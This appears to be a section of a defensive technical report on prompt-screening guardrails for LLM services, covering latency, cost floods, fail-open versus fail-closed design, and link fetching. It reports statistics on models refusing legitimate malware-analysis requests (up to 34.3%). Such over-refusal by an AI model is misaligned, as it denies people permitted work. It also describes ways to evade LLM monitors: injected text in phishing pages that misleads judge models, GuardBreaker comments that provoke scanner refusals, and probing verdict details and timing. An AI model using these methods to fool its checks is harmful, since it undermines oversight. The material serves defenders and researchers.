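By default, OpenAI's toolkit starts the input guardrail and the main model together to shorten the wait for users. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail blocks the prompt. It recommends running the guardrail first when starting the main model would cost too much or be too risky, and running both together when a fast response matters more than avoiding work on prompts that may be blocked.

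The choice depends on how long the screen takes. Suppose the main model needs 0.3 seconds for prefill and another 10 seconds to generate a 500-token reply. In the Singapore government's test, the encoders took about 0.04 seconds per prompt and the deployed judge took 1.52. If the service shows nothing until it has a verdict, the times are roughly these:

| Screen | First words appear if the screen runs first | First words appear if both start together | Main model's time spent before a block, if both start together |
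|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.34 s | 0.30 s | 0.04 s of 10.3 s |
| Judge | 1.82 s | 1.52 s | 1.52 s of 10.3 s |

Running the encoder before the model adds a delay that few people would notice, so there is little reason to give up any of the saved accelerator time by starting them together. Starting the judge and the model together shortens the wait for the first words by only 0.3 seconds, because the service must still hold the reply until the judge finishes. But the model generates text during that wait, so the user gets the complete answer about 1.5 seconds sooner. The service could show the first words earlier, but it might then have to withdraw text the user had already read.

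Starting the judge and the main model together gives up about 15% of the saving on a full-length reply. If the service blocks 1% of prompts, that is 0.15% of the main model's time. The blog post *The Guardrail Tax* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends starting them together because tokens are wasted only on the rare blocked request, while everyone else gets a faster answer. That is probably right for a chatbot with few attacks.

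The saving can disappear for the prompts a screen is most likely to catch. At the same speed, the main model would finish a 30-token refusal after 0.9 seconds, before the judge had returned a verdict, so cancelling the request would save nothing. The application must also cancel blocked requests, because if it only ignores the reply, the accelerator will keep generating text that nobody receives.

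A compromise is to run the screen alongside prefill but start decoding only after the screen clears the prompt. A blocked prompt then wastes at most the prefill. With the judge, the first words still appear after about 1.5 seconds, but the complete answer arrives 1.2 seconds later than if decoding had not waited for the screen. This suits services with short prompts and long replies, because decoding takes most of their accelerator time.

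A service with several checks can also run them in parallel before the main model starts, as AWS does with the policies in a guardrail. If three checks take 20, 40 and 100 milliseconds, the user waits 100 milliseconds rather than 160, and the main model still does no work on a blocked prompt. Running checks in parallel means some extra screening, because checks that run in sequence can stop at the first block. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends parallel execution for independent checks, especially those that wait for an outside service. It warns against parallel execution for checks that alter the prompt, since the result may depend on which check finishes first. A filter that removes card numbers should therefore finish before the other checks begin.

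A cascade also reduces the accelerator time spent on screening. If the encoder checks every prompt and sends 5% to a four-billion-parameter model, screening takes on average about 0.29% of the accelerator time that the 49-billion-parameter model uses, compared with 4.1% if the four-billion-parameter model checks every prompt.

### Floods of costly prompts

Some attackers want to waste accelerator time rather than get a forbidden answer. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, describes this attack in the announcement of its firewall for AI. An attacker can make a model use an exceptionally large amount of computing power, which can slow the service for other users and raise the cost of running it. OWASP calls this attack "model denial of service" in its list of risks.

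A jailbreak classifier may not help against a flood of requests, because every prompt in it can be harmless. A request to summarise a long novel breaks no rule about dangerous content and doesn't try to override any instructions. The classifier would correctly label a thousand such requests from one account "benign", and would add its own processing to each one. The harm comes from the number and size of the requests, which a classifier that judges one prompt at a time can't measure.

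Cloudflare's remedy is rate limiting, which caps how many requests each session can send in a given time. *Secure Your AI APIs with Apigee & Model Armor*, a post on Google Cloud's community site, likewise presents usage limits as a way to control spending and Model Armor as a separate layer that checks content. One request can contain a thousand times as many tokens as another, so the operator also needs limits on the length of prompts and replies, and on the total tokens each account can use. An attacker can get around per-account limits by using many accounts, so a service may need a limit on total spending too.

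Screening saves a lot of accelerator time when a service is flooded with prompts that the screen recognises. Suppose a script sends a known jailbreak so often that it makes up half of all prompts, and the main model would have answered each copy with a short refusal. With g at 0.53, blocking them saves about 26% of an average request's accelerator time per prompt received, while screening uses 0.09%. This is the clearest case in which an input screen saves more accelerator time than it uses. A rate limit might stop the same script with even less computation, but it would not catch a jailbreak that thousands of people had copied from a forum and each sent once.

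Requests that Anthropic's classifiers refuse still count against the customer's rate limit. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where Anthropic says it has measured few false positives, but not to cybersecurity. A biologist may therefore have to pay when a classifier refuses a legitimate prompt by mistake.

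Fallback needs spare capacity as well. Each attempt counts against the rate limit of the model that ran it, and if the fallback model has reached its limit, the API returns the original refusal. A burst of flagged prompts could use up a company's limit on the fallback model. Honest customers whose prompts were flagged by mistake would then get a refusal instead of a weaker answer.

### Measuring the saving

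None of these vendors reports a measured saving from a live service. Song and Wang don't say how many cycles Model Armor saves, AWS describes a billing rule, and Infor's zeros come from a sample response in its documentation.

An operator could measure g by running Google Cloud's Model Armor in inspect-only mode and recording how many tokens the main model uses on flagged prompts. This would show whether flagged prompts mostly lead to short refusals or long answers, but not how people behave after a block. To include retries, the operator could randomly assign users to blocking or inspect-only mode and compare total accelerator time per user, including screening. The operator would also have to label a sample of the blocked prompts by hand, so that refusing honest users didn't count as a success. The experiment lets attacks through for some users, so it is acceptable only if the main model's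 own safeguards can be relied on for a few weeks.

Reducing the work doesn't necessarily reduce the number of accelerators needed, because operators usually buy or rent enough for the busiest hour. A service that needs 20 accelerators at its peak would have to cut its peak load by 5% before it could give one up, and a screen that saves 0.1% of the work will not achieve that. The spare time may shorten queues slightly, but the operator will pay the same for the chips.

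## What screening adds to the attack surface, and what it removes

NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or extract data from it. A chatbot's message box is one of these points, and so is every web page or email that an agent can open. A screen behind the message box removes none of them, because anyone can still type an attack there. It only makes the attack less likely to reach the model. The screen also adds points, because it is software that processes text from attackers. Vendors' claim that screening reduces the attack surface therefore doesn't hold under NIST's definition.

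### What a blocked prompt can't reach

Suppose a bank's assistant can look up a customer's account, make payments and save notes to memory for later conversations. An attacker who manipulates the main model could misuse the payment tool or save a false note that would affect those conversations. Staff who rely on the assistant's summaries might also act on false information. If the screen blocks the attacker's prompt before the main model runs, the prompt can't affect the model, its tools, its memory or the people who read its output.

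The screen doesn't protect against prompts it misses or text that the assistant fetches later. For example, a customer's request to summarize an invoice is harmless, so the screen should pass it, even if the invoice contains instructions for the model.

The bank therefore needs checks around the tools as well. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, and its toolkit includes guardrails that can check a tool call before and after it runs. However, these guardrails cover only functions the developer has defined, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails* page. They do not cover the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and changing files, which are among the tools an attacker would most like to control.

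Removing a tool reduces the attack surface, because no prompt can make an assistant pay anyone if it can't make payments. Cloudflare points out that an ordinary banking app accepts a fixed set of operations, such as showing a balance or making a transfer, and the bank can secure those operations. With a language model, it notes, people can ask for anything in everyday language. The bank could let the assistant prepare a payment but require the customer to confirm it in the banking app. An attack that got past the screen would still need the customer's approval to make a payment.

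### A parser, a second model and another company

Before a screen can classify anything, a parser has to separate the developer's instructions, the user's message and outside documents. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* page described a filter that looked for indirect injections only in text the developer had marked as a document, so it would not check a web page that the developer forgot to mark. Developers also had to rewrite special characters in the document so that the parser would process it correctly. Screens that accept PDFs and Office files need more complicated parsers, and software that opens such files has a long history of exploitable bugs.

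The danger a screening model adds depends on what it can output. An encoder such as Prompt Guard 2 only returns scores, so an attacker can make it return the wrong score but nothing else. A guard model or judge generates text and can follow instructions, so it is open to prompt injection just as the main model is. Prompt injection is more dangerous if the model has tools. *GuardBreaker*, a report from the Slovak security company ESET, warns that attackers could hijack an analysis agent's calls to outside tools, such as programs that unpack compressed files, and use them to deliver and run malware. A judge that screens prompts rarely needs tools, so an operator can avoid this risk by not providing them.

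Many screens also send the prompts to another company. Cloudflare's firewall sits in front of the main model and scans every request. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, sells a gateway that routes a customer's AI traffic through a central point and inspects prompts and responses. The screening company has to receive every prompt, because nobody knows which are attacks until the screen has checked them. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, 99.9% of the prompts the bank sends out are ordinary customer questions, including some about debts, divorces and missed payments.

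The screening company may keep some of this. According to Techzine's *CrowdStrike expands Falcon with security for AI interactions*, CrowdStrike's product logs exchanges with AI systems, and customers can use the logs for compliance and for investigating incidents. The logs would help the bank reconstruct an attack, but they are also another copy of private conversations that someone could steal. The product can also stop passwords from reaching an AI model, though it has to process the passwords itself to recognise them.

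A bank can avoid sharing prompts with a screening company by running a small classifier on its own servers. If it already rents its main model from a cloud company, using that company's screen at least doesn't send the prompts to anyone new. Hashing the prompts before sending them, as some services do with web addresses, wouldn't work because a classifier needs the text itself.

### Failing open and failing closed

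A screen can crash, time out or lose its network connection. A service fails open if it then sends prompts to the main model unchecked, and fails closed if it refuses them.

Security standards generally favour failing closed. NIST defines *fail secure* as shutting down in a way that keeps the system secure. It defines *fail safe* as shutting down in a way that protects specified data, property or lives but might still allow a security breach, as when an electric door unlocks during a fire. A failed check should have the same result as a denial, according to STIG Viewer (2023), a site that publishes the US military's security requirements. For example, a function that checks whether a user is authorised should return "false" if it hits an error. Under an older firewall requirement (STIG Viewer, 2014), a failed device must either stop forwarding traffic or keep enforcing its rules.

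If Microsoft's filter was down or too slow, the request went ahead without filtering. The response still carried the usual success code, and only an error message inside it showed that the filter had not run. An application that checked only the code would have shown customers unfiltered answers without anyone noticing.

Whether the bank's screen should fail open or fail closed depends on what the assistant can do. Suppose the screen normally catches 90% of attacks but fails for half an hour, and 3,000 prompts arrive in that time, three of them attacks. Failing open would let through 2.7 more attacks than usual on average. Failing closed would leave 2,997 legitimate prompts unanswered, and if each costs the bank $1 in extra phone calls, the total is about $3,000. If the assistant can make payments and a successful attack does $2,000 of damage on average, failing open costs $5,400, so the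 bank should fail closed. If the assistant only explains the bank's products and an attack does $50 of damage, failing open costs $135 and is the better choice. The two choices cost the same when an attack does about $1,110 of damage.

These averages assume that attackers don't know about the failure. An attacker who can cause it, perhaps by flooding the screen with requests, can save attacks for that half hour, and three attacks may become 300. Failing closed would stop those attacks but would also let the attacker shut down the assistant at will. The average cost of $1 also understates the harm to a customer whose card has just been stolen and who urgently needs to block it.

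The bank doesn't have to treat every request alike:

| What the customer wants | What the bank could do while the screen is down |
|---|---|
| A branch's opening hours | Show a fixed page that needs no language model |
| An explanation of a charge | Refuse, and offer a phone number |
| To block a stolen card | Offer a button in the ordinary app |
| To pay someone new | Refuse in the assistant, and send the customer to the ordinary app |

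This arrangement fails closed for the language model but keeps the urgent services running. The bank could also keep a small encoder on its own machines as a backup, which would miss more attacks than the usual screen but still catch some.

A timeout on a single prompt needs stricter treatment than a general outage. If the screen is handling other prompts normally, something about that prompt may be causing the delay. Passing it unchecked would let an attacker bypass the screen by writing prompts that are slow to screen.

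### Phishing pages that address the judge

An attacker may also be able to make a working screen return the wrong verdict. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) measured how often this happens when a language model judges whether a web page is phishing. The attacker controls the whole page, so they can include text aimed at the model as well as the victim.

Researchers built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. From these they made 2,000 test pages, each with one of 25 messages in one of eight places where visitors would rarely notice it. The messages were meant to make the model call the page harmless or fail to give a usable verdict. Four models each received the page's HTML, a screenshot and the address. Without the messages, every model had identified all ten pages as phishing in five out of five trials.

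The researchers tested a minimal prompt, a more detailed one from earlier work and their own defence, InjectDefuser. They counted an attack as successful if the model failed to return a valid verdict of "phishing". The last two columns come from separate tests of InjectDefuser, one on real phishing pages with added messages and one on legitimate sites.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | InjectDefuser, real pages | Legitimate sites flagged with InjectDefuser |
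|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 20.4% | 25.2% |

InjectDefuser has three parts. The first marks the page's content as untrusted, using boundary markers with random identifiers that an attacker can't predict, and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. It also splits the page's address into its components so that the registered domain is easy to find. The second, which is optional, looks up the real domains of the brand the page appears to represent. The third checks that the model's answer has the required format, repairs small errors and treats large ones as a possible sign of manipulation.

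With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 failed on only five of the 2,000 artificial pages. But it failed on 20 of the 225 real phishing pages with added messages, so the lower failure rate may be too optimistic. Llama 4 still failed on most of the artificial pages. Gemma improved, but the share of legitimate sites it wrongly flagged rose from 6.5% with the minimal prompt to 25.2% with InjectDefuser. An operator can't rely on the defence to make a weak model safe.

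Screens that never open the page have a similar problem. In another test, Koide and colleagues put the messages only in the address. With the minimal prompt, Grok failed on 33.5% of these 200 tests. InjectDefuser reduced that to 8%, but the ordinary detailed prompt reduced it to 2%, so the more elaborate defence isn't always better. The weakness remained when the models only had to decide whether a page asked for login details. Llama 4 failed on 25% of 40 pages and GPT-5 on 20%.

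Nobody in the study adapted the messages to beat InjectDefuser, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest. However, Koide and colleagues searched for real phishing pages that used this method and found no clear examples. With GPT-5, their system took nearly 15 seconds per site, including about three seconds for InjectDefuser's own processing. That delay might be acceptable when a security team is checking a queue of suspicious links, but a customer waiting for a chatbot to reply would be unlikely to tolerate it.

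### GuardBreaker

Attackers have already tried something similar on scanners that look for malicious code. On 10 September 2026, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia, ESET reported a technique it calls GuardBreaker. ESET found it in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install a program that downloads further malware.

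The group had added a comment, which has no effect when the script runs, asking for help with something that language models refuse to assist with. ESET believes the comment was meant to make an AI scanner refuse and stop before reaching the malicious code. The company doesn't report that any scanner was fooled, so the case shows what attackers are trying but not how well it works. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* had already described similar text at the start of a spyware file in June.

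A scanner's refusal doesn't indicate whether the file is safe. The danger comes from software that searches the scanner's answer for the word "malicious" and lets the file through if the word is missing. Such software fails open even though nothing has crashed. ESET recommends that missing output trigger further checks and that no single language model have sole authority to declare code safe.

Models also refuse legitimate requests, so a refusal does not prove an attack. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend computer systems. The model refused 12.2% of all requests and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, although every request was legitimate. An automated scanner with well-written instructions might be refused less often, but some harmless files would surely still cause refusals.

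A refusal should therefore count as an unfinished check. Suppose a scanner passes 940 of 1,000 files, flags ten and gives no verdict on the other 50. Passing those 50 would let through any file an attacker wrote to cause a refusal, while blocking them would probably stop many harmless files. The operator should hold them and use a different method, such as matching them against known malware or running them in an isolated environment. Juraj Janosik of ESET argues in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that some of these methods may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

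The same rule applies to a screen for prompts. A judge that refuses to answer, returns a badly formed verdict or runs out of tokens has not cleared the prompt. The attack rates in the phishing study therefore overstate the risk to a service that follows this rule. Those rates count both pages that the model called harmless and pages on which it gave no valid verdict, and the service would hold the second group for another check.

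### Opening a link to inspect it

Some screens fetch the page behind a link before classifying the link. The request then comes from the operator's computer, which may be able to reach systems that outsiders can't. Suppose the bank's screening server is on the same network as a staff website that needs no password because only computers on that network can connect to it. A customer can't open that site from home, but if he submits a link to it, the screen might open it. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. Even if the screen never shows him the page, he could infer from an error message or a long delay that the site exists.

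Fetching a link can also trigger an action, because many websites don't follow the convention that opening an address should only retrieve information. A link in an email may confirm an account, cancel a booking or unsubscribe the reader from a mailing list as soon as anything opens it. If a customer asks the bank's assistant whether such a link looks genuine, the screen may trigger the action without her agreement. Removing cookies from the request doesn't prevent this, because the address itself often contains the code that authorises the action.

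An operator can greatly reduce the risk of a link reaching internal systems by fetching pages from an isolated machine that can't connect to the internal network. The machine should also refuse internal addresses, including any that a public page redirects it to. Isolation doesn't stop a link from triggering an action when it is fetched. To limit that risk, the screen should first check the address against a list and fetch the page only when there is a good reason, such as an agent being about to open it anyway.

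### What a verdict gives away

An attacker can learn much more from a detailed refusal than from a plain one. In the example on Microsoft's page, the error for a blocked prompt lists hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence separately, with a severity level for each. A plain yes or no has two possible values, while four categories with four levels each have 256 possible combinations. If the level for violence drops from high to medium after an attacker rewords his prompt, he knows the change helped, even though the filter still blocked the prompt.

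The error goes to the application, so the developer can decide how much of it to show. The bank could tell customers only that the assistant can't help with the request, offer a phone number and keep the categories in its logs. Honest customers would then find it harder to work out why an innocent question failed. A writing tool for adults might reasonably name the category, since its users need to correct false alarms and a successful attack does less damage. Neither service has to hide that it blocked the prompt. Hiding it would cause the problems that Anthropic had with its hidden safeguard.

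Response times can also expose the screen. A small encoder may reject a prompt in 40 milliseconds, while the main model usually takes longer to write a refusal. An attacker who times the replies can often tell which of the two blocked the prompt, even if the wording is identical. Delaying replies to blocked requests would hide the difference without using any accelerator time, but honest users would wait longer to learn that their requests were blocked.

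A verdict can reveal information about the material a user submits. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes how a model's guardrails can point defenders to security problems. If a model reviews a program normally but refuses when it reaches one function, that function may deserve a closer look. An attacker with a copy of the program could use the same refusal to help find a flaw.
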